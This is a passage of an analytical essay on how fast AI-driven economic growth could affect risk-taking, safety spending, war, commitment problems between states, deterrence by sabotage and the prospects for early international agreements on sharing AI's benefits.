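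In the model, poorer countries also have reason to accept more risk than richer ones. At a γ of 2, Americans should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth, while people who consume half as much should accept up to 4%. Both face the same risk, so a poorer country could reasonably want to continue when a richer one wanted to stop. Growth that reached poorer countries would narrow this disagreement.

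Governments could also spend money on making AI safer without stopping it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies will spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's average income. In the paper's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and safety spending could remove at most half of that risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national income each year. The average across many combinations of assumptions is above 8%, although the best level is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

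Jones points to the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. So a rich society can make large sacrifices for safety when people are already dying. For AI, he told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount to spend on safety was at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year, far above current spending. The gap between that amount and current spending suggests that wealth has given governments a reason to be careful but has not made them act on it.

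### Can growth carry the world past the danger?

Growth could reduce danger in the long run even if new technology is always risky. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a planner who can give up some consumption to make technology safer. While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the yearly risk of catastrophe rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern for pollution.

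Whether civilisation can survive indefinitely again depends on γ. If γ is above 1, the yearly risk eventually falls fast enough to give it some chance. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain. With logarithmic utility, for example, the yearly risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and these risks add up without limit.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year, and the risk of catastrophe is now about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten years of exposure to the risk.

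This is a real argument that a compressed century could be safer than a slow one, and it holds even if governments delay somewhat. If technology improved by 20% a year and governments did nothing for safety, the simulation's other numbers imply an accumulated risk of about 3% after ten years and 24% after twenty. At the ordinary pace, the total future risk is 35% even with the best policy throughout, so governments could do nothing for the first decade of faster progress and still face less total risk if they then acted well. But if the yearly risk started at 1% instead of 0.1%, ten years of inaction would bring a 27% chance of catastrophe.

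The argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If developing technology ten times faster makes each year ten times as dangerous, the total risk stays the same, because the dangerous period is a tenth as long. The total rises if haste causes extra mistakes and makes each year more than ten times as dangerous, which seems plausible where testing depends on human work that AI cannot speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes acceleration safer in more cases, but they accept that acceleration's effect on this kind of risk is ambiguous. The abstract of a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), still concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

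Their planner also decides for the whole world, which no government can do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) notes that a failure to coordinate could prevent the extra safety spending, as could an early decision that fixed an AI system's goals before people understood the dangers of growth. International cooperation is therefore one of the model's assumptions, and the model can't show that growth will produce it.

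### Are rich countries more peaceful?

The strongest claim that wealth prevents war comes from the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who wrote in *Economic Freedom and Peace* (2005) that prosperity was sufficient to produce peace. He estimated that countries scoring below 2 out of 10 for economic freedom were about 14 times as prone to conflict as those scoring above 8. But this estimate compares free and unfree economies rather than rich and poor ones.

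Gartzke's later and more careful article, *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), looked at pairs of countries after the Second World War and found that development, open markets and similar interests all predicted fewer military disputes. Once he included these factors, democracy no longer seemed to matter. He expected development to affect neighbours and distant countries differently. Rich neighbours have less reason to fight over land, because they can buy what it produces and because occupying a modern economy is expensive. But wealth also pays for ships, aircraft and missiles that let a state fight far from home. The United States and China are on opposite sides of an ocean, so the peaceful effect on neighbours may have little relevance to them.

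Allan Dafoe re-examined Gartzke's analysis in 2011 and found that the result on democracy depended on leaving out some communist countries and the years before 1966, on adding controls for region, and on a mistake in handling time. Correcting these problems restored the link between democracy and peace. Markets may still have an effect, but Dafoe's criticism makes it hard to know how much of the peace among rich countries comes from their wealth, since most of them are also democracies and many are US allies.

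In a large study of alliances and trade, Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei (2015) found that wars per pair of countries were about a tenth as frequent from 1950 to 2000 as from 1820 to 1949. Trade grew enormously in the later period, but so did the number of countries, many of them too small and far apart to fight each other, and nuclear weapons arrived. Katherine Barbieri found in 1996 that countries with close trade ties before the Second World War were more likely to get into military disputes. Conflict also reduces trade, and when Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny allowed for this in 2004, they found no remaining effect of trade on conflict.

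Charles Boehmer and David Sobek reported in 2005 that countries at a middle level of development were the most likely to get into military disputes. These countries could afford to fight, and their economies still depended enough on land and raw materials to give them a reason to. AI could move some countries through this stage very quickly. It could also give richer countries a similar reason to fight if energy, minerals and sites for data centres became the main limits on growth.

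### Does fast growth make people more generous?

Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed about 20,000 Americans for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023). They found less zero-sum thinking (the belief that one person or group can gain only if another loses) among people whose families had moved up economically. International surveys also showed less of it among people who had grown up while their country's economy was growing quickly.

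If growth shapes people's views mainly in childhood and youth, a ten-year boom would come too late to change the views of most people governing during it. Xi Jinping, born in 1953, was about 25 when China's long boom began. The effect on future leaders could also differ between countries, since many younger Chinese grew up with much faster growth than younger Americans did. The surveys mostly concern wealth and groups within a country, and someone who believes everyone can get richer may still believe only one country can be the strongest.

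In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, fair and democratic. People judge their lives against their own past and against other people's. When they are clearly better off than before, they worry less about how they compare with others. In American history, Friedman links stagnation to hostility towards immigrants and minorities, though he treats the New Deal reforms of the 1930s as a major exception.

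If governments think similarly, growth could reduce their concern about relative gains. But people get used to higher incomes, so growth would have to continue for the effect to last. A boom that stopped after ten years could leave people far richer but still disappointed.

Mancur Olson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963). Fast growth changes which skills, regions and industries are valuable. Some people become rich without having the political power or social position they think they deserve, while others lose both income and status. Both groups have weaker ties to the existing order. Average income can rise while most people get poorer. For example, if 100 people start with equal incomes, and 20 of them triple their income while the other 80 lose an eighth of theirs, average income rises by 30%.

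Friedman and Olson can both be right, because Friedman's argument requires most people to share in growth, while Olson's is about what happens when many don't. An AI boom that replaced workers without compensating them would be closer to Olson's case. A government facing angry voters might also blame a foreign rival, which would make an agreement with that rival harder to defend at home.

In *Long Cycles* (1988), Joshua Goldstein divided history since 1495 into economic upswings and downswings, each pair lasting about fifty years. Wars between great powers were about as common in both, but those during upswings killed far more people. He argues that this is because governments can afford big wars after years of growth.

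This evidence is suggestive but thin. Five centuries contain only about ten such cycles, and many economists doubt that the cycles exist. Goldstein also had to date many of them from prices, which wars push up. The long boom after the Second World War was one of the fastest in history, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. There is some separate support for the idea that growth makes states bolder. Boehmer studied individual countries from 1875 to 1999 and found that faster-growing states were more likely to respond with violence when another state challenged them.

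### When a shortage of money led to restraint

Some important arms agreements succeeded partly because governments could not or would not keep paying for weapons. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new battleships. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921, and Britain owed the United States large war debts. The United States could have afforded to outbuild both, but Congress did not want to.

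In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. They agreed to scrap many ships, stop building battleships for ten years with a few exceptions, and limit the total tonnage of their battleships. The American, British and Japanese limits were in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Cost gave these three governments a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't alone explain why they reached one. Battleships were also easy to count, and Britain and the United States promised Japan that they would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

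The Washington Naval Treaty saved money on battleships, and the navies spent some of it on cruisers, which had a size limit but no limit on numbers until 1930. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. By then its economy was growing quickly again and the armed forces had much more political power. The political change was probably more important, but the tight budgets that had supported the treaty were also gone.

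The Soviet Union was under even greater pressure in the 1980s. Western estimates of its military spending were often 15% of national output or more, at least twice the American share. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, reducing its export income. That October, Gorbachev told his colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its abilities. It then agreed to scrap its intermediate-range missiles, announced a cut of 500,000 troops without waiting for a treaty, and accepted large reductions in conventional and long-range nuclear weapons.

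Yet the Soviet economy was already struggling under Gorbachev's predecessors, who kept building weapons. North Korea kept its nuclear programme going through a famine. Economic trouble helped Gorbachev persuade others to cut weapons, but it would not have been enough without a leader who wanted to cut them.

Greater wealth would not automatically remove this pressure. If two rivals both become ten times richer and each builds ten times as many weapons, the race takes the same share of their income as before. But the people paying for it may mind less, because at a γ of 2, losing a tenth of one's income reduces well-being only a quarter as much for someone four times richer. The same diminishing marginal utility that makes rich societies willing to pay for safety also makes them willing to pay for weapons. A contributor to the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* makes a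 related objection to Aschenbrenner's early work on growth and risk, arguing that the fear of being conquered can make countries spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are.

Scarcity is an even weaker source of restraint for AI than it was for battleships. A treaty that limited battleships saved money because the ships earned nothing, but a data centre can pay for itself by selling AI services, so limiting data centres could cost a government tax revenue. Tight budgets might still encourage limits on purely military AI, or on projects too expensive for any company to profit from.

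### Danger before wealth, and the price of a pause

Wealth can make people more careful only after they have it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk keeps rising for decades before the planner gives up any consumption for safety. In a compressed century, new weapons could arrive in the first few years, when most households and governments are only a little richer than today. Governments could respond to the wealth they expect, because a better future makes survival more valuable, but they would have to look further ahead than they usually do.

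Fast growth also means that a pause gives up more income. The table uses Jones's formula to show the smallest extinction risk that would justify a one-year pause if γ is 2. It assumes that the pause removes that risk for good and leaves the economy permanently one year behind.

| Growth rate | At today's income | At twice today's income | At four times today's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.33% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
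| 10% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

As people get richer, smaller risks are enough to justify a pause, but faster growth raises the risk needed. If growth suddenly rose from 2% to 30%, the risk needed would become about eleven times larger. It would return to its original level only when people were ten times richer, which would take almost nine years at 30% growth.

The same problem appears in a milder boom. If incomes roughly double in ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect without an industrial boom, growth is about 7% a year. The risk needed to justify a pause would jump from 0.33% to 1.1% at the start of the decade and still be about 0.5% at the end, so governments would have a weaker case for pausing throughout the decade than they have now. With logarithmic utility, the extra wealth would lower the required risk even less. At 30% growth, it would fall only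 from 4.2% to 3.4% as incomes quadrupled.

These calculations assume that the pause removes the risk. A pause that only delayed the risk would be worth much less, while one that gave researchers time to solve a safety problem could be worth several years of growth. Tom Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he reported that pausing for some time was best in certain cases.

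Spending money could sometimes improve safety at a lower cost than pausing. At 10% growth, a one-year pause would leave consumption in every later year about 9% lower than it would otherwise have been. Spending 1% of output on safety would cost much less, and the amount available would grow with the economy. Governments in a boom might therefore agree to pay for joint safety research or better protection against theft even if they would refuse to pause. But this works only if safety researchers can use the money quickly enough, and waiting may be the only way to reduce some risks.

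## Would rapid shifts in power make promises between states unreliable?

Governments might agree to share the wealth from AI or to pay for safety together, but even a deal that both sides want fails if one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. It can even lead to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rival to keep it from becoming stronger.

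### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there is some peaceful division that both would prefer to a war. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they hide how strong or determined they are, because bluffing can win them a better deal. Another is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, even if they agree about everything else, including who would probably win.

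Suppose a rising state promises to respect its neighbour's interests. Once it is stronger it can demand more, and the neighbour will usually give way, because fighting has become a worse option. Both governments can foresee this, even if neither is especially greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining state can attack without expecting an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

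In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that Austria-Hungary fell apart, but nobody could have held it to that promise once its army had grown. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk a war but didn't cause the First World War by itself. German leaders also misjudged whether Russia and Britain would fight.

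### A worked example

The danger from a shift in power depends on how large the shift is compared with how much a war would destroy. In an invented example, 10% of the total value comes today and 90% comes in the future. A declining state that attacks now has a 60% chance of winning everything, but the war destroys 10% of all value, so attacking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the total.

To prevent the war, the rising state can hand over everything at stake today, which is worth 0.10. It can also promise a share of the future, but only as much as it will still be willing to give up later. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 20% by then, war will be worth only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the future to the declining state, and the rising state will give up no more than that. The whole offer is worth 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.26, so the declining state does better by attacking now. If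 its chance falls only to 55%, the offer is worth 0.55, which is just enough to keep the peace.

Growth can lead to war even in this milder case. If AI makes the future so rich that the present holds only 1% of all value, the rising state can hand over very little before it becomes stronger. Its best offer drops to 0.50, and the other state would attack unless war would destroy at least about 82% of all value.

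That last result assumes that the rising state dictates the terms once it is stronger, as in Fearon's model. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining state makes the offers, so the rising state gets only what it could have won by fighting. The table compares the two assumptions. War now is worth 0.54 in every row.

| Later chance of winning | Share of value in the present | Best offer if the rising state sets later terms | Best offer if the declining state sets them |
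|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 55% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A large shift in power breaks the peace under either assumption. Growth does less harm if the declining state keeps some bargaining power, but it can still be enough to break the peace. With a fall to 45%, for example, the best offer in Powell's version is 0.55 if the present accounts for 10% of all value and 0.51 if it accounts for 1%.

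Powell also gives a simple rule for states that care mostly about the long run. War follows if

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of value that war destroys. If war destroys 10%, a fall of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half of everything, no fall is large enough, which is a good reason to think that nuclear weapons help keep the peace.

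### How fast can power shift safely?

Power usually shifts gradually, which lets a rising state compensate its rival along the way. Extending Fearon's model to gradual change gives a speed limit. The peace holds as long as the declining state's chance of winning falls each year by less than

$$\frac{(r-g)\,\bigl(1-q(1-d)\bigr)}{1-d}$$

Here q is its current chance of winning, r is the rate at which states discount the future, and g is the growth rate of whatever they are dividing. The table shows the limit when q is 60% and r is 3% a year.

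| Share of value that war destroys | Safe fall per year, no growth | Safe fall per year, 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 4.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 28 points | 9.4 points |

If the declining state's chance of winning a war falls by 40 points over 35 years, it loses about 1.1 points a year. Without growth, that is slow enough to avoid an attack even if war would destroy only 10% of all value. In a compressed century, the same fall might take three and a half years, or about 11 points a year, which is more than seven times the limit for such a war. At that speed, the prospect of losing 90% of all value would still deter an attack without growth, but not quite with 2% growth. Once growth matches the discount rate, the limit falls to zero.

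These numbers overstate the appeal of war, because the model assumes that the winner keeps everything forever and that leaders know their chances. Real leaders have to worry about losing office, misjudging their chances, or winning a ruined country. Governments also tend to look only a few years ahead. That weakened the argument that abundance would make them restrained, but here it reduces their incentive to attack, because a government that discounts the future at 10% a year can tolerate a fall of about 5 points a year instead of 1.5.

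### Thucydides's Trap and the historical record

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The political scientist Graham Allison named this pattern "Thucydides's Trap". He counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war.

That is a rate of 75%, but the sample is so small that a 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 93% even if the cases were independent. Like the famous treaties, the cases also aren't a random sample, and critics have disputed which state was rising in several of them. Donald Kagan argued that Athens was not growing stronger in the years before its war with Sparta.

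Allison's list also mixes different causes of war. He treats Japan as the rising power and the United States as the ruling one in 1941, yet Japan attacked. Japanese leaders expected to fall behind quickly, because the United States had cut off their oil and was building a much larger navy. The commitment problem explains the attack better than a ruling power's fear of being overtaken. Michael Beckley argues more generally that rising powers become most dangerous when their growth stalls and they expect to decline.

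The peaceful cases are encouraging, but each took place under favourable conditions. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, and Britain spent the following decades making concessions to the United States. In 1901, for instance, it gave up its right to share control of a future canal across Central America. The shift was slow, Britain had more pressing worries in Europe, and few of its most important interests were at stake in the Americas.

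China's share of world output, adjusted for price differences, rose from roughly 2% in 1980 to 19% in the early 2020s. No great-power war followed, but the share rose by an average of only about 0.4 percentage points a year, so this case is limited evidence about a shift ten times as fast.

The Soviet bomb is a closer match for AI, because the shift in power was both rapid and widely expected. Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union built up its arsenal. In 1950 the US Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, after he told a reporter that he was ready to bomb Soviet nuclear sites. The Truman administration rejected preventive war on political and moral grounds, and because the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. But the Baruch Plan had already failed, partly because neither side trusted the other's promises about what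 would happen after the balance of power changed.

Moscow's power then collapsed between 1989 and 1991, and its leaders did not fight to stop this. Because Russia had nuclear weapons, it could lose its empire without fearing invasion. Promises from this period fared less well. In February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev that NATO would not move an inch eastwards if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. Historians disagree about whether he meant only East Germany, and no treaty contained the assurance. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

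Rapid shifts in power don't usually have to end in war, especially between nuclear powers. But even a peaceful shift can leave the weaker side with promises that nobody enforces, which is enough to make states wary of signing later agreements.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Some researchers think AI could shift power further than any earlier technology has. A country has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough for it to dominate all the others. In the worked example, a country with this advantage would reduce its rival's chance of winning a later war to about zero, and the most the leading country could credibly offer its rival would be today's 0.10.

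*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The essay gives a more than 50% chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. No other country could then punish it for breaking a treaty. Rivals might willingly accept a country having superintelligence if they were sure it would share the benefits, but they would have to rely on its goodwill.

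An attack is only one way to gain such an advantage. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether a country could gain one through economic growth alone, without breaking any international rule. At ordinary growth rates, two economies growing equally fast keep the same relative size. But AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work people do) could let an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, so a larger economy would increase its lead over a smaller one.

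Suppose one economy has 60% of world output, another has the remaining 40%, and each economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. When the larger economy has doubled, the smaller one has grown by half, and the larger one's share has risen to 67%. Its share reaches 86% when it is ten times its original size, and 98% when it is a hundred times its original size.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow together. A country with 25% of world output, roughly the American share, would fall behind a trading bloc of all other countries. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies combined already have that much. He thinks the United States could reach about 70% by itself if AI raised its share as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's.

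A bloc might also hesitate because its members fear one another. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country wouldn't face this problem because its government could stop it from splitting. But a potential partner has good reason to worry about being left behind later, which is another form of the commitment problem.

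Davidson is most persuaded by another objection, that countries can copy technology more cheaply than they can invent it. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that expands today's controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

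Even a temporary lead could have lasting effects if the leader used it to claim most of the resources in space. Other countries might have no clear moment to object, since each factory and launch would look like ordinary business. That would make economic dominance hard to prevent by treaty. A promise to stay within some share of world output would also be hard to believe, because companies would have strong reasons to exceed it.

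### Does economic dominance matter against nuclear weapons?

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania). He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can win even if it is much poorer.

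To escape this, an AI leader would need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or build an almost perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AI could make either reliable. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, and thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its plans at random so that no intelligence could predict them. A missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

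IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly suggests that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise nuclear weapons before rivals noticed and intervened. These arguments seem strong for countries that have well-protected arsenals and time to adapt. They are weaker if a new detection method works before the target country has built more submarines or decoys, which is more likely when technology moves fast. They also don't cover most countries, which have no nuclear weapons.

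Nuclear deterrence also protects only what a state would risk nuclear war to defend. A leading state could break promises to share medical advances, allow access to its AI or leave room for others in space without threatening anyone's survival, and its rivals would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over that. For the United States, China and Russia, deterrence may therefore prevent the commitment problem from leading to invasion, but do much less to stop it from undermining treaties.

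Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a government could attack because it wrongly believes a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

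Sarah Kreps, also writing in the RAND collection, thinks the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that faster, more open development could shorten it. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that racing makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Openness would help with the miscalculations that concern Kreps. But in Fearon's model, states can go to war even when they know everything about each other, so better information might only make a declining state more certain that it was losing power.

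### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't trust the promises of whichever state comes to lead in AI, they could try to stop any state from gaining a large lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which no state would make an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage might begin with secretly degrading a training run and go as far as bombing data centres.

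The proposal has some theoretical support. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who study states that can choose to become stronger, for example by building nuclear weapons. The threat of preventive war can deter such an effort without any fighting if rivals can see it, but rivals who can't see it may attack on suspicion. The United States did this in 2003, when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

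Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show which AI algorithms run inside it or how well they work. An improvement in software could therefore produce the kind of hidden shift in power that makes states attack on suspicion.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr makes the related criticism that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should strike, so each side would study the other's progress with something close to paranoia. He also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. And he thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while this scheme relies on each side's readiness to attack first.

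The need to hit hundreds of targets is a stronger argument against bombing than against secret sabotage, which can be cheap and deniable. But sabotage has had modest results. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them fairly quickly. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger and more secret weapons programme. If states respond to sabotage by hiding and scattering their data centres, inspectors will also find it harder to check compliance with a future treaty.

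Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, make their societies and data centres harder to damage, and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the promises alone would not be enough. The rest of his case depends on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. But many small steps can still add up quickly, as they have for AI time horizons.

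Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend protecting the AI industry against attack and preparing to counter rivals' new weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In the worked example, this limits how far a state's chances fall if it loses the race, so it has less reason to attack beforehand. But the owner of a data centre that can survive sabotage also has less to fear from breaking an arms control agreement.

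*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to artificial general intelligence as a series of games between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the simplest game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the situation worse. So does repeating the game, although repetition often helps cooperation in games of this kind. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

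Results like these depend heavily on the payoffs the modeller chooses, but this one fits the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which two rivals worked together against a danger to both. An agreement to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists is also less exposed to the commitment problem than a promise to share power, because a state that pulls ahead will probably still want to keep such AI from terrorists.

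### Would fast diffusion keep power balanced?

If every advance spread within weeks, no country could get far enough ahead to make its promises worthless. Davidson expects advances to spread a lot by default. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in a German factory, leaving the robots and know-how in Germany. Rivals can also learn from a product's outputs, take hardware apart, or steal technology they can't buy. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training techniques.

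Mueller suggests that China might therefore prefer to be a fast follower, letting American companies do the expensive research and concentrating on using the results. A government with that plan would have little reason to attack American AI projects, since it would be destroying work it hoped to copy.

But a short delay matters more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a country six months behind has AI with a little over half the leader's time horizon. If they double every 3.6 months, the same delay leaves it with less than a third. In an intelligence explosion with monthly doublings, it would have less than a sixtieth. Diffusion keeps power balanced only if the delay shrinks about as quickly as progress accelerates.

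A country that copies a model also needs enough chips to use it on a large scale. Two countries might have the same AI system, but if one has ten times as many chips, it can run about ten times as many copies. Chip factories take years to build and depend on suppliers in several countries, so they probably spread more slowly than software. Export controls widen the gap between countries, which is why Davidson thinks a coalition that used them could get further ahead.

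Diffusion can also create a commitment problem, because it turns the leader into the declining state. A country that expects its lead to last only a year may want to use it while it can, for example by sabotaging rival projects or demanding a favourable treaty. The United States was in roughly this position before the Soviet Union built its own bomb and did not attack, which is reassuring. However, an AI leader might have less bloody options than bombing cities, and might therefore be more tempted to use them.

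A country that is pulling ahead can make itself more trustworthy by giving up some of its future strength now. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The AI equivalent might be to let rivals build large data centres on their own soil, or to give them shares in leading AI companies. Chips in a rival's hands are much harder to take back than a promise, unless the seller can switch them off remotely. Shares are less secure, since the company's home government could seize them.

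The size of each transfer also matters. Powell describes an earlier model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that gives its owner military strength. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states adjust peacefully. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance suddenly and sharply. Delivering chips in small batches would resemble the gradual case, while handing over a complete superintelligent system would resemble giving up the mountain pass. A leading state that wanted to reassure its rivals would therefore do better to transfer power in small steps, starting early, while the rivals were still strong enough to respond if it stopped.

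## Is agreement easier before anyone knows who will lead?

A country that could still lose has more reason to agree that the winner should share, because it may turn out to need the help. Once a country is far ahead, it has little reason to hand chips or shares to its rivals. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise now that, if it reaches superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a state would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

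The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea to work out what a just society would look like. He imagined people choosing its rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. Governments racing to build AI know much more than Rawls's imaginary people, because they can count their chips and researchers. They are unsure only about how the race will end.

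### What uncertainty adds to a deal

Suppose states A and B are racing, and the winner will get 90% of everything and the loser 10%. Both have logarithmic utility. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share that each would accept instead of racing.

| Chance that A wins | Smallest share A would accept | Smallest share B would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
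| 80% | 58% | 16% | 26% |
| 95% | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 99% | 88% | 10% | 2% |

At even odds, both states prefer any split between 30–70 and 70–30 to a race. When A is 99% sure to win, it will offer B at most 12%, which is barely more than B would get by losing. If the states had linear utility, they would not benefit from reducing risk at any odds, but a deal would still save them the cost of racing.

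These figures assume that A and B agree about the odds. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each will settle for 47% and a deal is still possible. If each puts its chance above about 73%, their demands add up to more than 100%.

Countries made a similar bargain over space. The Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from claiming the Moon as their territory, opened for signature on 27 January 1967. Neither superpower could be sure of landing people there first, and that same evening a fire killed three American astronauts during a test for the Apollo programme. The United States landed first, two and a half years later, and never claimed the Moon. But it gave up very little by keeping this promise, since nobody could yet make money from lunar land. A 1979 agreement went further and called for an international system for sharing the Moon's resources, but the United States, the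 Soviet Union and China all stayed out of it.

### How long the opportunity would last

Uncertainty about who will lead can make agreement easier only if both governments believe that AI could make one of them dominant. Otherwise, they will see no reason to insure against losing. Agreement also requires that neither is too confident of winning and that each expects the winner to keep its word.

Governments will probably take AGI more seriously as it gets closer, but by then they will also know more about who is ahead. The best time for a deal is after they are convinced AGI matters but before the winner is clear, and faster progress shortens that period. Suppose governments become convinced when AI can do a month of skilled work by itself, and the winner becomes clear when it can do a year's. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, that period lasts about 25 months,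 and if it doubles every 3.6 months, about 13. The first SALT talks took 30 months, longer than either. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that superintelligence might not make treaties much faster to negotiate, which is one of their reasons for starting early.

Rapid change could make agreement easier by making any lead less secure. If a single software discovery could overturn a country's lead within months, even the leader would have reason to want an agreement that protects countries that fall behind. But such a discovery could instead put one country too far ahead for others to catch up, and nobody would know beforehand which it would do.

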